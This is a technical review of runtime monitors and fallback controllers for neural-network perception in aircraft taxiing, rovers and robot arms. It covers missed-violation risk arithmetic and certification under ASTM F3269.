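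Nesti and colleagues applied the same principle to a rover that drove along a corridor with a camera and a lidar. The fallback and the monitor used only the lidar, partly because distance estimates from cameras are less accurate and depend on the lighting. The monitor defined three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stopped the rover. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within the lidar's 100 ms measuring period. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones' speed limits slowed the rover in the bends, and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

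The experiment did not test neural vision, however, because the camera was used only to recognise a printed code at the end of the course. The driving network, the monitor and the fallback all relied on the lidar, so a lidar fault could have caused errors in all three at once.

The team also ran the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines, so that a crash or break-in on the network's side could not disable the fallback. On the pendulum, the monitor also checked that new commands from the network arrived on time.

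### Stopping on the ground and in the air

Sha and colleagues treat a dedicated safety controller as optional, intended for systems that are not fail-safe. A fail-safe system does no damage when it fails. A taxiing aircraft with good brakes is nearly fail-safe, because once stopped it can stay there indefinitely without knowing its position. But a stationary aircraft on an active runway obstructs others that are landing or taking off.

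An aeroplane must keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback has to fly it, using trusted measurements of speed, height and attitude, until it can land. If the monitor flags the runway position as unreliable during an approach, the fallback might climb away for another attempt. That works only while the aircraft has enough height and speed, so the set of states from which the fallback can recover changes during the approach. A delay in switching that is harmless early on may be fatal near the ground. Cofer lists the choice between landing and going around as a further challenge for the team at Collins Aerospace. The team's design for avoiding other aircraft in flight includes a baseline avoidance function as the alternative to the learned one.

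### Returning control

After the system recovers, it should normally return control to the network. If it does so at the same boundary that triggered the switch, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. The network pushes the system over the boundary, the fallback brings it back just inside, and the network pushes it out again. This chattering makes the motion jerky and wears out the machinery.

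The standard remedy for chattering is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control to the primary controller stricter than the condition for switching to the fallback. On the pendulum, the fallback took over at an index of 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. Jäger and colleagues tested several return thresholds and found no systematic effect, apparently because their recoverable sets extended well beyond the region in which control returned. Their switching logic also prevents chattering between the two fallbacks, because it switches only to the one with the shorter guaranteed recovery time.

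For the taxiing aircraft, the network's safety proof applies again only once the aircraft is within 5 m of the centreline. A sensor accurate to 1 m can confirm this when it reads 4 m or less. A sensor accurate to 8 m is good enough for a fallback, but it is not accurate enough for returning control to the network, because even a reading of zero could mean the aircraft is more than 5 m away.

An aircraft that has stopped in front of a skid mark keeps taking nearly the same picture, so an alarm caused by the mark may continue until the light changes or someone moves the aircraft. The boundary trigger does not have this problem. The rover did not restart automatically, because a human operator had to acknowledge each safety stop before the network could drive again.

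### The cost of false alarms

Cheng's improved race-track monitor raises a false alarm about once every 80 seconds. If each one caused a 20-second stop, the vehicle would be stationary a fifth of the time.

Designers can reduce the number of stops by waiting for several alarms in a row, but this uses up the time available for switching. In the taxiing example, requiring two consecutive alarms would let the first bad estimate through even if the monitor detected it. The aircraft could then be at 10 m when the fallback took over, with no allowance for a missed violation.

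Smaller safety margins also reduce false alarms. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones narrow because the corridor was only about 2 m wide, and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They judged the narrow zones acceptable because the network could not normally command more than 1 m/s.

### The Collins Aerospace demonstration

The taxiing demonstration by Collins Aerospace gives the system a choice between normal speed, slow and halt. Its architecture follows ASTM F3269, a standard for containing unassured functions in unmanned aircraft. Four monitors check the network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline:

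- The GPS monitor adds up the measured velocity over time to estimate the distance. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate, and serves when the other two are unavailable.
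- The confidence monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data.

A selector continually picks the position monitor with the most reliable estimate. A contingency manager then checks the aircraft's current position, and the point where it would come to rest, against the permitted area. The team generated both components from formal specifications, along with proofs of their correctness.

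This design is mostly a boundary trigger. Three of the monitors measure the aircraft's position independently, so the system doesn't have to infer from the network's behaviour whether the network's estimate is wrong. The confidence monitor has the smaller role of helping the aircraft resume normal taxiing after a temporary slowdown or halt.

Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. In the taxiing example, suppose that halving the speed also halves the steering movement and the disturbance in each step. A bad estimate then moves the aircraft at most 2.5 m, so two in a row take it from 5 m to at most 10 m, and the system can tolerate two bad steps instead of one.

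The team created a defect by training the network only on morning images, then ran it at four in the afternoon. In another test, they trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs show that the mechanism works against a gross defect, but Cofer's presentation gives no rates of missed dangers or unnecessary stops. Cofer also asks whether designers can always find monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. On a taxiway they can, because GPS and a painted line provide simple alternatives to the network.

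### A robot arm under replayed images

A different experiment used a perception trigger and a fallback that did not need the camera. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. A neural network controls the robot from camera images, 30 times a second. An attacker replaces the live images with earlier recordings, so the network acts on outdated images. Because the recordings are genuine images of the same task, a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images would probably not flag them.

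A small, secret random movement added to each command exposes the attack, because recorded images show the arm responding to an earlier movement instead of the current one. A second network predicts how the images should change after each command, and the detector accumulates the differences between prediction and observation into an estimated probability of attack. If this probability stays above 0.9 for long enough, the fallback controller slows the robot to a stop, using trusted sensors in the arm instead of the camera.

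The robot came within 3 cm of the person's arm in 20 of 30 attacked runs without switching and in none with switching. The reported minimum clearance rose from 2.3 to 12.2 cm.

In a separate test, the detector recognised 29 of 30 attacks after they had begun, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, or about 37 commands. In the remaining run, it had raised an alarm before the attack began. It recognised no attacks without the secret movements. The delay was short enough for this task, but the taxiing aircraft in the worked example could tolerate a delay of at most one command. The detector also raised false alarms in six of 30 runs without an attack, so frequent interruptions would be a problem in practice.

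Parameshwaran and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee, and they have not yet tested the system on a physical robot. They plan to study what happens when the person keeps moving after the robot has stopped. A stationary arm cannot get out of the way, so even here stopping is a safe fallback only if we assume that nothing will move into the arm.

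## How a missed violation voids the guarantee

A missed violation makes one premise of the safety proof false. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies to the aircraft on the taxiway, so it gives no information about where the aircraft will go next. Ruchkin and colleagues call the guarantees "void" in this case.

A missed violation does not necessarily lead to an accident either. On the centreline, the simplified aircraft can tolerate an error of 6 m. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) simulated an aircraft steered by TaxiNet. From some starting positions the aircraft stayed on the runway despite large network errors, but from others, errors too small to count as failures built up until it left the runway. An error bound that allowed those small errors would be too wide, since a valid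 proof rules out failure as long as the error stays within the bound.

Designers need a further premise to conclude that a violation is dangerous. Ruchkin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that a run stays safe once the assumptions have failed, using the premise that few runs outside the verified set are safe. A proof with generous margins makes that premise false, because it leaves many safe runs outside the set. The proof therefore cannot give the chance that a missed violation causes harm, and designers have to measure it.

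### The full premise of the monitored design

Without a monitor, the proof for the simplified aircraft assumes that the perception error never exceeds 1 m. A monitored design drops that premise but adds others about the monitor, the switch and the fallback. The example of switching to a fallback had pavement 12 m either side of the centreline, estimates clipped to 6 m, and brakes that stop the aircraft within one step. For that aircraft, the full claim is as follows. If

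1. the plant model is right and no gust exceeds 2 m;
2. the monitor raises an alarm whenever the perception error exceeds 1 m;
3. the fallback takes over before the controller acts on a second bad estimate;
4. the aircraft is within 10 m of the centreline at that moment;
5. the brakes stop it within one step;

then an aircraft that starts within 5 m of the centreline never goes more than 12 m from it.

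The conclusion is weaker than the original 5 m band. Each of the last four premises can also fail in its own way:

| Premise that fails | Worst case in the example | What the designers can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | two bad estimates take the aircraft to 15 m, and the network keeps steering | nothing about its position |
| Timing | the fallback takes over at 15 m | the aircraft stops, but off the pavement |
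| Recoverable state | the aircraft is already at 9 m, and one bad estimate takes it to 14 m | the alarm is correct and normally early enough |
| Working fallback | the brakes need three steps, and gusts carry the aircraft from 10 m to 16 m | the alarm and the switch both worked |

The fourth premise normally follows from the third, because one bad estimate can take the aircraft from 5 m to 10 m at most. It no longer follows if an earlier missed violation has left the aircraft at, say, 9 m, because one bad estimate can then take it past 10 m. A missed violation that did no harm itself can therefore cause the response to a later violation to fail, even though the monitor catches the later one.

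Few experiments test these premises separately. *Dual Stress* (2026) tests whether a monitor for a navigation controller raises alarms early enough. In 85 simulated scenarios, the team commanded full braking from the moment of the alarm and changed nothing else. This avoided the collision in 82 scenarios. The team has not yet tried the same braking at times when no alarm sounded, so the result does not show how much the timing of the alarm contributed.

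In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint. A Simplex design that checked only for immediate driving risks detected none of these faults, and the car completed about 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the completion rate to 73%.

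Neither study's monitor checks a neural perception network. Studies of activation monitors often don't test the switch to a fallback. For example, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) scores a robot's internal activations but tests no fallback. It notes that a deployment test would have to measure missed failures and usable warning time.

### From missed violations to accidents per hour

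If a monitor sometimes misses, designers can estimate how often the misses cause harm:

accidents per hour = v × m × h

Missed violations cause an expected v × m × h accidents per hour, where v is the number of violations per hour, m is the chance that the monitor misses a violation, and h is the chance that a missed violation causes an accident. For example, assume the perception error exceeds its bound once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 5% of violations, and 10% of missed violations cause an accident. The accident rate is then 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 per hour, or 5 accidents per million hours.

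US and European certification guidance for large aeroplanes sets stricter limits on the rate of more severe failures. A catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a major one once in 100,000. The illustrative rate is 5,000 times the catastrophic limit and 50 times the hazardous limit, but half the major limit. Whether the monitor is good enough therefore depends partly on how much damage an aircraft does when it leaves the taxiway.

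For cars, *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) proposes a target of 1 to 10 million hours between collisions. It uses a figure of about 100,000 hours between severe accidents for human drivers. Five accidents per million hours is one every 200,000 hours, which is twice the human interval but well short of the target.

Oboril and colleagues calculate the accident rate in a similar way, without a separate term for a monitor. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the chance of being in a situation where an error causes a collision, and treat the two as independent. That assumption is doubtful when fog both hides a stationary car and causes the traffic jam it is standing in. Their full model partly accounts for this dependence by using separate rates for different types of driving and ranges of speed.

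In the formula for the taxiing aircraft, the 10% has to be the share of *missed* violations that cause harm, which may differ from the share of all violations that do. If half the missed violations caused an accident, the rate would be 25 accidents per million hours. The 5% miss rate is also optimistic. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues combined missed 52% of wrong outputs. With the harmful share still at 10%, that miss rate would give 52 accidents per million hours.

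The formula also assumes that every alarm prevents the accident. If the fallback fails to prevent a share r of the accidents it should avert, the rate becomes

v × h × (m + (1 − m) × r)

In *Dual Stress*, braking failed to prevent three of 85 collisions, or 3.5%. If r is 3.5%, the illustrative rate rises from 5 to 8.4 per million hours, even though the monitor is no worse. A complete estimate would also include accidents caused by false alarms, which Oboril and colleagues found less important on German motorways. At 130 km/h, a false detection that makes a car brake hard for one second can cause a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 m away.

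### Why repeated frames may not help

A camera takes many images during a violation, so the monitor seems to have many chances to catch it. If the monitor has a 5% chance of missing the violation in each image, independently of the others, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

Those ten images may all show the same skid mark. If the mark shifts the network's estimate and the resulting activation pattern lies in the comfort zone, the monitor accepts all ten for the same reason. The chance of missing the violation then stays at 5%, however many images the camera takes. Even if only one miss in 100 had a cause that lasted for all ten images, the chance of missing the whole violation would be at least 0.05%, about five billion times the figure for independent misses.

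The safety case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* includes a scenario in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the chance of a miss is 5% per image and misses are independent, the probability of 14 in a row is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. But if each miss makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9^13, or about 1.3%.

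*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that standard tracking models treat detections at successive moments as independent, and instead models failures that persist over time. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated cars following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%, and the length of the longest gap between detections mattered much more.

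A per-image miss rate is therefore not enough to calculate an accident rate. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a separate formula that converts the probabilities of single-image errors into a limit on the probability of a dangerous sequence. The formula can differ between operating conditions, because errors may be nearly independent in clear weather and strongly linked in other conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a car is about to turn left across traffic, and repeated errors in the position of an oncoming vehicle produce a wrong estimate of its speed, which leads to a dangerous turn.

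Waiting for the view to change would make the images more independent, but the simplified aircraft can tolerate only one bad step before the fallback has to act.

### Causes that affect the network, monitor and fallback together

Rain can break several premises of the monitored guarantee at once. Reflections on wet tarmac may cause a perception error, and drops on the lens may blur the image for any monitor that uses the same camera. The aircraft also takes longer to stop, and if braking needs three steps instead of one, the recoverable offset shrinks from 10 m to 6 m. Testing the monitor in rain and the brakes separately on dry ground would miss this combination.

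Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by AI, warns that shared sensing, model or timing failures can invalidate both the check that permits a command and the assumptions behind the fallback. It therefore recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually. Timing can fail even when the camera works. If the network, the monitor and the switch run on one overloaded computer, the estimate, the alarm and the takeover may all be late.

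Adding monitors helps less than their separate miss rates suggest. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss the same violation 0.25% of the time. If instead a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that defeats both, that cause alone contributes 0.5% and independent misses add 0.2%, for a total of 0.7%. Adding a third monitor with the same miss rate lowers the total only to 0.51% if the same cause defeats it too. Removing the shared cause would reduce joint misses more than adding further monitors.

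Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting points and treated disagreement among them as a sign of failure, but in some positions all five agreed on a wrong estimate. They also trained a separate image classifier to detect failures. One of the test runways had yellow lines that appeared on none of the training runways. The lines confused TaxiNet, and the classifier predicted these failures poorly. A gap in the training data can therefore affect both a network and its monitor, even if the monitor doesn't read the network's activations.

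The fallback must also be independent. Even straight-line braking, which needs no position sensor, depends on a working switch and adequate grip.

### How many violations a test needs

As calculated earlier, a test with 299 independent violations and no misses supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one violation, the test needs 473 independent violations in total to support the same claim.

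One aircraft that breaks the error bound once in 1,000 hours would need 299,000 hours, or about 34 years of continuous taxiing, to produce 299 violations. Stricter targets need much larger tests. The table uses the same illustrative violation and harm rates and assumes the fallback always works after an alarm.

| Target for accidents | Highest acceptable miss rate | Violations to catch without a miss |
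|---|---|---|
| 5 per million hours | 5% | 59 |
| 1 per million hours | 1% | 299 |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 per billion hours | 0.001% | about 300,000 |

In practice, designers have to provoke violations, for example by simulating glare or skid marks, but 299 images of the same skid mark count as roughly one trial.

It can be easier to reach the same target by changing another factor. A better network lowers the violation rate, and a slower aircraft or a wider taxiway lowers the chance of harm. If the violation rate and the chance of harm each fell by a factor of ten, the miss rate could be 100 times higher for the same accident rate.

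### TaxiNet with and without a guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated how a run-time guard affects the whole taxiing system. They divided the aircraft's offset into five ranges and its heading into three. They replaced the camera and network with a table, based on the 11,108 test images, that gives the probability of each possible estimate for each true range. A simple controller then turns the aircraft left or right or keeps it straight. Together these form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A model checker can use it to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees.

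The guard consists of rules about neuron values in three layers of TaxiNet. The team learned the rules from 5,554 other images by looking for values that accompanied an error of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. When an image matches a rule, the system discards the image and takes another. It aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 17.9% of the test images.

The published probabilities give the following results for an aircraft that starts on the centreline, points straight ahead and makes three moves.

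| Outcome | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard more than halves both risks, although it misses most errors. TaxiNet put the heading in the wrong range on 3,333 images, and the guard accepted 2,190 of them, or 66%.

A small improvement at each step can have this effect because leaving the taxiway takes three mistakes in a row. Almost all the risk comes from one sequence, in which the aircraft wrongly turns right and then twice fails to turn back. The guard lowers the probability of the first mistake from 26.6% to 23.7%, the second from 19.9% to 14.9%, and the third from 17.2% to 11.1%. Together, these reductions lower the product of the three probabilities by 57%.

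Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if errors on different images are independent. If whatever caused the second mistake always caused the third, the risk of leaving the taxiway would be 5.3% without the guard and 3.5% with it. Both figures are much higher than before, and the guard removes only a third of the risk.

Persistent causes would also make aborts more likely. The model treats rejections as independent, so ten in a row have a probability of about 1 in 30 million. If the scene doesn't change and each new image is as bad as the last, up to 17.9% of attempts to read the camera could end in an abort. Păsăreanu and colleagues interpret the low abort probability as evidence that the fail-safe mechanism is effective, but that probability depends on the rejections being independent.

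### A later study with a detector and a fallback

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the combined effect of a monitor and a fallback on TaxiNet in a flight simulator, using different runways, times of day and cloud conditions. They trained a neural network to approximate the set of starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds. They then trained the monitor, an image classifier, on 240,000 images, each labelled by whether its state belonged to this set. The monitor therefore predicts failure of the whole system rather than a large perception error. When it raises an alarm, the fallback slows the aircraft slightly, and repeated alarms can bring it to a stop.

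With the detector and fallback, the share of the state space that led to failure fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a relative reduction of 42%.

The detector's misses probably explain only a small part of the remainder. The team had used conformal prediction on 40,000 calibration images to set the detector's threshold to catch 99.5% of failure images. At times of day absent from the training data, it caught an average of 99.2% across five airports. Its lowest rate was 98.1%, at Newark in clear weather, where it missed 1.9% of failure images, nearly four times the 0.5% target. Newark was also absent from the training data, so the conditions for the statistical guarantee did not hold there.

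The fallback and the starting states seem to be a larger problem. Some aircraft start so close to the runway edge that they cannot turn back in time. The fallback is also slow, because each alarm reduces the speed by only 0.01 m/s. The system can run at 25 images a second, and at that rate an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s would take 20 seconds to stop, twice the period the analysis covers.

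## Certification credit under ASTM F3269

The maker of an aircraft that steers by a neural network must convince an aviation authority that the whole design is safe before the aircraft can enter service. Certification credit is the weight the authority gives a piece of evidence in that decision. F3269, a standard from ASTM International, describes how designers can seek credit for monitoring a function in operation when they cannot show beforehand that the function is reliable.

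### Why neural networks fit design-time assurance poorly

Developers traditionally gain approval through design-time assurance, showing before the aircraft flies that each piece of software and hardware will work as intended. They first assess what would happen if a function failed. The severity of the worst outcome sets the function's design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence. The main guidance documents are ARP4754A for aircraft systems, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

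For ordinary software, developers write detailed requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and confirm that no code lacks a requirement. At the higher assurance levels, tests must also exercise every decision in the program.

These checks reveal little about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that machine learning derives a function from data, whereas conventional developers code it from requirements. No single weight in TaxiNet implements a requirement, so developers cannot trace requirements to individual weights. Exercising every decision in the code is easy but uninformative, because the program is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions that runs in full for every image. Nobody can write the most important requirement, that the estimate be within 1 m of the true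 offset, as a condition on pixels.

### The components and the two limits

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) defines a complex function as any function that has not gone through accepted design assurance. It can be a neural network, a car part, or a commercial autopilot whose source code is unavailable. Run-time assurance surrounds the complex function with four kinds of component that have design assurance. For the taxiing aircraft, the complex function is the perception network together with the steering rule.

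| Component | Task | In the taxiing example |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | checks incoming data and passes on only assured data | checks the readings of a GPS receiver |
| Safety monitor | decides which function should be in control | compares the aircraft's offset with a limit |
| Switch | passes on exactly one output at a time | connects either the steering command or the brakes |
| Recovery function | provides an assured alternative output | brakes the aircraft to a halt |

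The monitor uses two limits. The predefined bounds mark where the aircraft is no longer safe, such as the pavement edges 12 m either side of the centreline. If the aircraft crosses them, the run-time assurance system has failed by definition. The trigger threshold lies inside the bounds, and the recovery function takes over when the aircraft crosses it.

The distance between the two limits has to allow for everything that can go wrong before the aircraft stops. Suppose the GPS receiver measures the offset to within 1 m and the monitor uses only that reading. With the network's estimates clipped to 6 m, one bad estimate and a gust can carry the aircraft 5 m outwards in a step. Brakes that stop the aircraft within one step can keep it safe if its offset is at most 10 m when they are applied, so the network may stay in control only while the true offset is at most 5 m. The monitor can confirm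 this only when the reading is at most 4 m, so the trigger threshold is 4 m.

The threshold falls to 2 m if the brakes need two steps, and to zero if they need three, in which case the network could hardly ever steer. Even the 4 m threshold causes some needless stops, because the aircraft can drift up to 5 m from the centreline while the network is working properly. ASTM recommends that designers choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and write that rate into the aircraft's specification.

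The recovery function does not have to bring the aircraft back inside the threshold. An aircraft that stops 9 m from the centreline is outside the threshold but within the bounds, and this is safe operation under the standard.

### The coverage rule

A monitor is useful only where a recovery function can act on its alarm, and a recovery function is useful only where a monitor can trigger it. ASTM expresses this as a rule about sets of operating conditions:

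covered conditions = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

Each M is the set of conditions in which design-time evidence shows that a particular monitor detects misbehaviour. Each R is the set in which such evidence shows that a particular recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. A condition is covered if it belongs to at least one M and at least one R.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft has one monitor, which uses GPS, and one recovery function, the brakes. The terminal blocks satellite signals, and the brakes have not been assured for use on ice.

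| Operating condition | Assured monitor | Assured recovery function | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry taxiway, open sky | GPS | brakes | yes |
| Dry taxiway beside the terminal | none | brakes | no |
| Icy taxiway, open sky | GPS | none | no |
| Icy taxiway beside the terminal | none | none | no |

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the working group that revised the standard, describes two options for such gaps. Designers can develop a new monitor or recovery function, or they can prohibit operation in the uncovered conditions. A guide cable buried beside the terminal, with a sensor on the aircraft to detect it, could support a second monitor and close the gap in the second row. The designers would have to ban the network from steering on ice unless they had a recovery function that works there.

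The covered conditions need not form one continuous region. In the table, the dry taxiway is covered on both sides of the terminal but not beside it, so the network would have to give up control before the terminal and could resume beyond it.

Designers must ensure that the system operates only where it has coverage. The aircraft therefore needs a dependable way to detect that it is nearing the terminal or that the taxiway is icy, and it cannot rely on the network for this. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations by Brat and Pai (2023) for NASA, adds that developers should verify that the conditions they assumed for the monitor and the fallback match actual operating conditions.

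The formula does not test whether a monitor and a recovery function work together. Suppose a monitor reliably raises an alarm after two bad estimates. By then the taxiing aircraft may be 15 m from the centreline, too far for the brakes to keep it on the pavement. The condition would still count as covered under the formula if designers had assessed the monitor and the brakes separately. To address this problem, the standard separately requires designers to quantify all delays from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. Nagarajan and colleagues also state the condition more strictly than the formula does, because they expect the monitor to trigger a *suitable* recovery function.

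### How the assurance effort moves

F3269 shifts the assurance effort from the complex function to the components around it. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a function that would need level A on its own. If designers bound it with run-time assurance, the monitor, the switch and the other assured components need level A instead. The recovery function may perform worse than the function it replaces, but it must be safe throughout that function's range of operation.

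The exchange is worthwhile only if the new components are easier to assure, so Brat and Pai recommend that a run-time assurance scheme be simpler to specify and validate than the function it observes. Comparing a GPS reading with a threshold easily meets that condition. A second neural network that checks the first would lack assurance for the same reasons as the first, so it could not serve as the safety monitor unless its developers found another way to assure it.

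The 2021 edition is also meant to let developers update the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval, because the approval rests mainly on the surrounding components. For the taxiing aircraft, developers could retrain the network on winter images without changing the GPS monitor or the brakes.

That benefit mostly disappears if the monitor reads the network's activations, because the developers would have to rebuild and recalibrate the monitor every time they retrained the network.

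### Partial credit for the network

F3269 doesn't require designers to treat the network as a complete unknown. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the argument for partial credit to a 2016 study of small-aeroplane autopilots by Hook and others. The argument is that if developers have already done some assurance work on the complex function, that work should earn some credit.

Partial credit could shorten monitor testing. Under the illustrative rates used earlier for missed violations, the monitor had to catch all 299 violations in a test to meet a target of one accident per million hours. If developers can show that the network breaks its error bound once in 10,000 hours instead of once in 1,000, catching all 29 violations in a smaller test is enough, because the monitor may then miss 10% of violations in operation.

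To show with 95% confidence that the network's violation rate is at most one per 10,000 hours, the developers need about 30,000 hours of representative operation without a violation. They would also lose much of the partial credit with each update, because the evidence describes the old version of the network. Relying on that credit therefore makes the network harder to update.

The coverage formula cannot represent this kind of trade, because a condition is either in a set or outside it. Partial credit would have to come from the safety assessment that determines how much assurance each component needs.

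Brat and Pai state that run-time assurance does not relieve developers of their obligations for the complex function. They argue that developers have to demonstrate the safety of the integrated system, and that assuring the complex function adds a further layer of defence against hazardous interactions. They cite F3269's warning against using run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function, and argue that without assurance objectives nobody could tell whether that design was poor.

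The disagreement matters more for neural networks than for other software. A commercial autopilot could in principle go through the usual process if someone paid for it, but parts of that process have no workable equivalent yet for a perception network. If the network's developers must meet the full obligations, a good monitor will not be enough to get the aircraft approved; otherwise, approval would depend almost entirely on the monitor and the fallback. Brat and Pai's position seems safer while perception monitors miss as many errors as they do, but it removes much of the reason for using F3269 with a network.

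### An activation-pattern monitor under the coverage rule

To add an activation-pattern monitor to the coverage table, designers would have to name the conditions in which it is assured to detect misbehaviour. Under ASTM's definition, "assured" means there is enough evidence that the item meets an acceptable level of rigour, and a mathematical proof is not required.

Developers can produce part of the evidence. A decision diagram over 21 neurons is a short program, so they can trace its requirements and test it like any other. They could show with high assurance that it raises an alarm whenever the current pattern is outside the stored set.

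F3269's coverage rule requires the monitor to detect behaviour that indicates the aircraft will leave its safe state, rather than unfamiliar activation patterns. The monitor may therefore ignore a 6 m error when the aircraft is on the centreline, because the error does no harm there. The rule is still demanding, because the harm depends on the aircraft's true position, which the activation pattern does not reveal.

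Designers could instead offer statistical evidence for a defined set of conditions, such as dry taxiways in daylight. Current results fall far short of what this would require, since the activation monitor in the runway tests by Dario and colleagues missed most errors even on ordinary images.

Independence is a further obstacle. Brat and Pai recommend that conditions that make the monitored function fail not also disable the monitor or the fallback, but in the same runway tests, heavy image noise degraded both the network and the monitor.

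For these reasons, an activation-pattern monitor cannot currently provide coverage by itself. It can still be useful in conditions that another monitor covers, where it may trigger a slowdown before the aircraft reaches the other monitor's threshold. If the activation-pattern monitor misses a problem, the other monitor's protection remains in place.

### Which data the monitor may use

ASTM requires the monitor's inputs to be assured data from the input manager. Everything the network produces is unassured. While preparing the second edition, the working group was still discussing whether the network's output should go straight to the monitor. The published edition routes it through the input manager whenever the monitor observes the complex function directly.

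The input manager applies two kinds of check:

- *Data conditioning* deals with form. It can reject values that are not numbers, limit a reading to its permitted range, or mark data as invalid.
- *Dynamic consistency checking* deals with plausibility. It compares independently measured quantities using known models of behaviour. If the wheels have turned far enough for 3 m of travel, for example, the GPS position should have moved by about the same distance.

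Both checks can work for the network's position estimate, but only the first has an obvious meaning for activation values. The input manager can confirm that a neuron's value arrived intact and lies in a plausible range, but no physical law determines what the value should be for a given view of the taxiway. The standard's list of interfaces also includes the complex function's output but not its internal values, so designers would have to define the activations as an additional output and agree with the authority on how to check them.

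How a monitor uses data matters as much as where the data come from. Suppose the monitor has the GPS reading and the network's estimate y. It can calculate where the steering command would take the aircraft and allow the command only if the reading minus 0.5y is between −7 and 7 m. After adding 1 m for GPS error and 2 m for a gust, the aircraft stays within the 10 m from which the brakes can recover. This monitor uses the estimate only to predict the controller's next action, so it does not rely on the estimate being correct. An activation monitor instead uses unassured values as evidence that the estimate is correct, so its conclusion is only as reliable as the link between those values and the estimate's correctness.

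Brat and Pai are more flexible about the monitor's inputs. Their general scheme lets a monitor observe the complex function's inputs, outputs and computation, and receive both trusted and untrusted data. In their view, whether a design should restrict the monitor to trusted data depends on the application and the level of assurance it needs.

### What may feed the recovery function

Recovery functions may accept only assured data from the input manager, so a fallback that steers by the network's estimate would break this rule.

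Braking in a straight line satisfies the rule because it needs no position data. A fallback that keeps taxiing can use the cruder sensor described earlier, provided that sensor is accurate to 8 m. The input manager must output the accuracy, precision, delay and update rate of its data along with the data, and the proof for the fallback can use those figures. The input manager may also combine data from several poor sensors to produce better data.

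The fallback must be able to work from GPS alone, even if designers check the network's estimate against GPS to treat it as assured data. An estimate that agrees with GPS passes this consistency test, but the fallback is most likely to be needed when the two disagree, and the estimate is then unavailable because it has failed the test.

F3269 allows a human to act as either the complex, unassured function or a recovery function, and the standard's examples include both. In the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, the pilot is the unassured function, and an autopilot takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a proposed design for a machine-learning autopilot in which the pilot is the second backup, after an automatic recovery function.

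### Monitoring the network or the aircraft

F3269 lets the monitor observe the complex function's output, the switch's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or any combination of these. For a perception network, this choice largely determines whether designers can show coverage.

A monitor of the aircraft's behaviour only has to measure position accurately enough, and does not have to recognise perception errors. It therefore covers the places where the position sensor has its stated accuracy, which engineers know how to establish. In the German Aerospace Center's design for a cargo drone, the monitor checks whether the drone is still inside its permitted area and ends the flight if it is not. The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration also relied mainly on independent position measurements.

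The drawback is that the designers need an assured position sensor. A GPS receiver accurate to 1 m would be good enough to steer by, so the network would have to offer some other benefit, such as a smoother ride or the ability to keep the aircraft moving during short gaps in GPS reception. The standard would not allow this during long gaps, because the GPS monitor has no coverage then.

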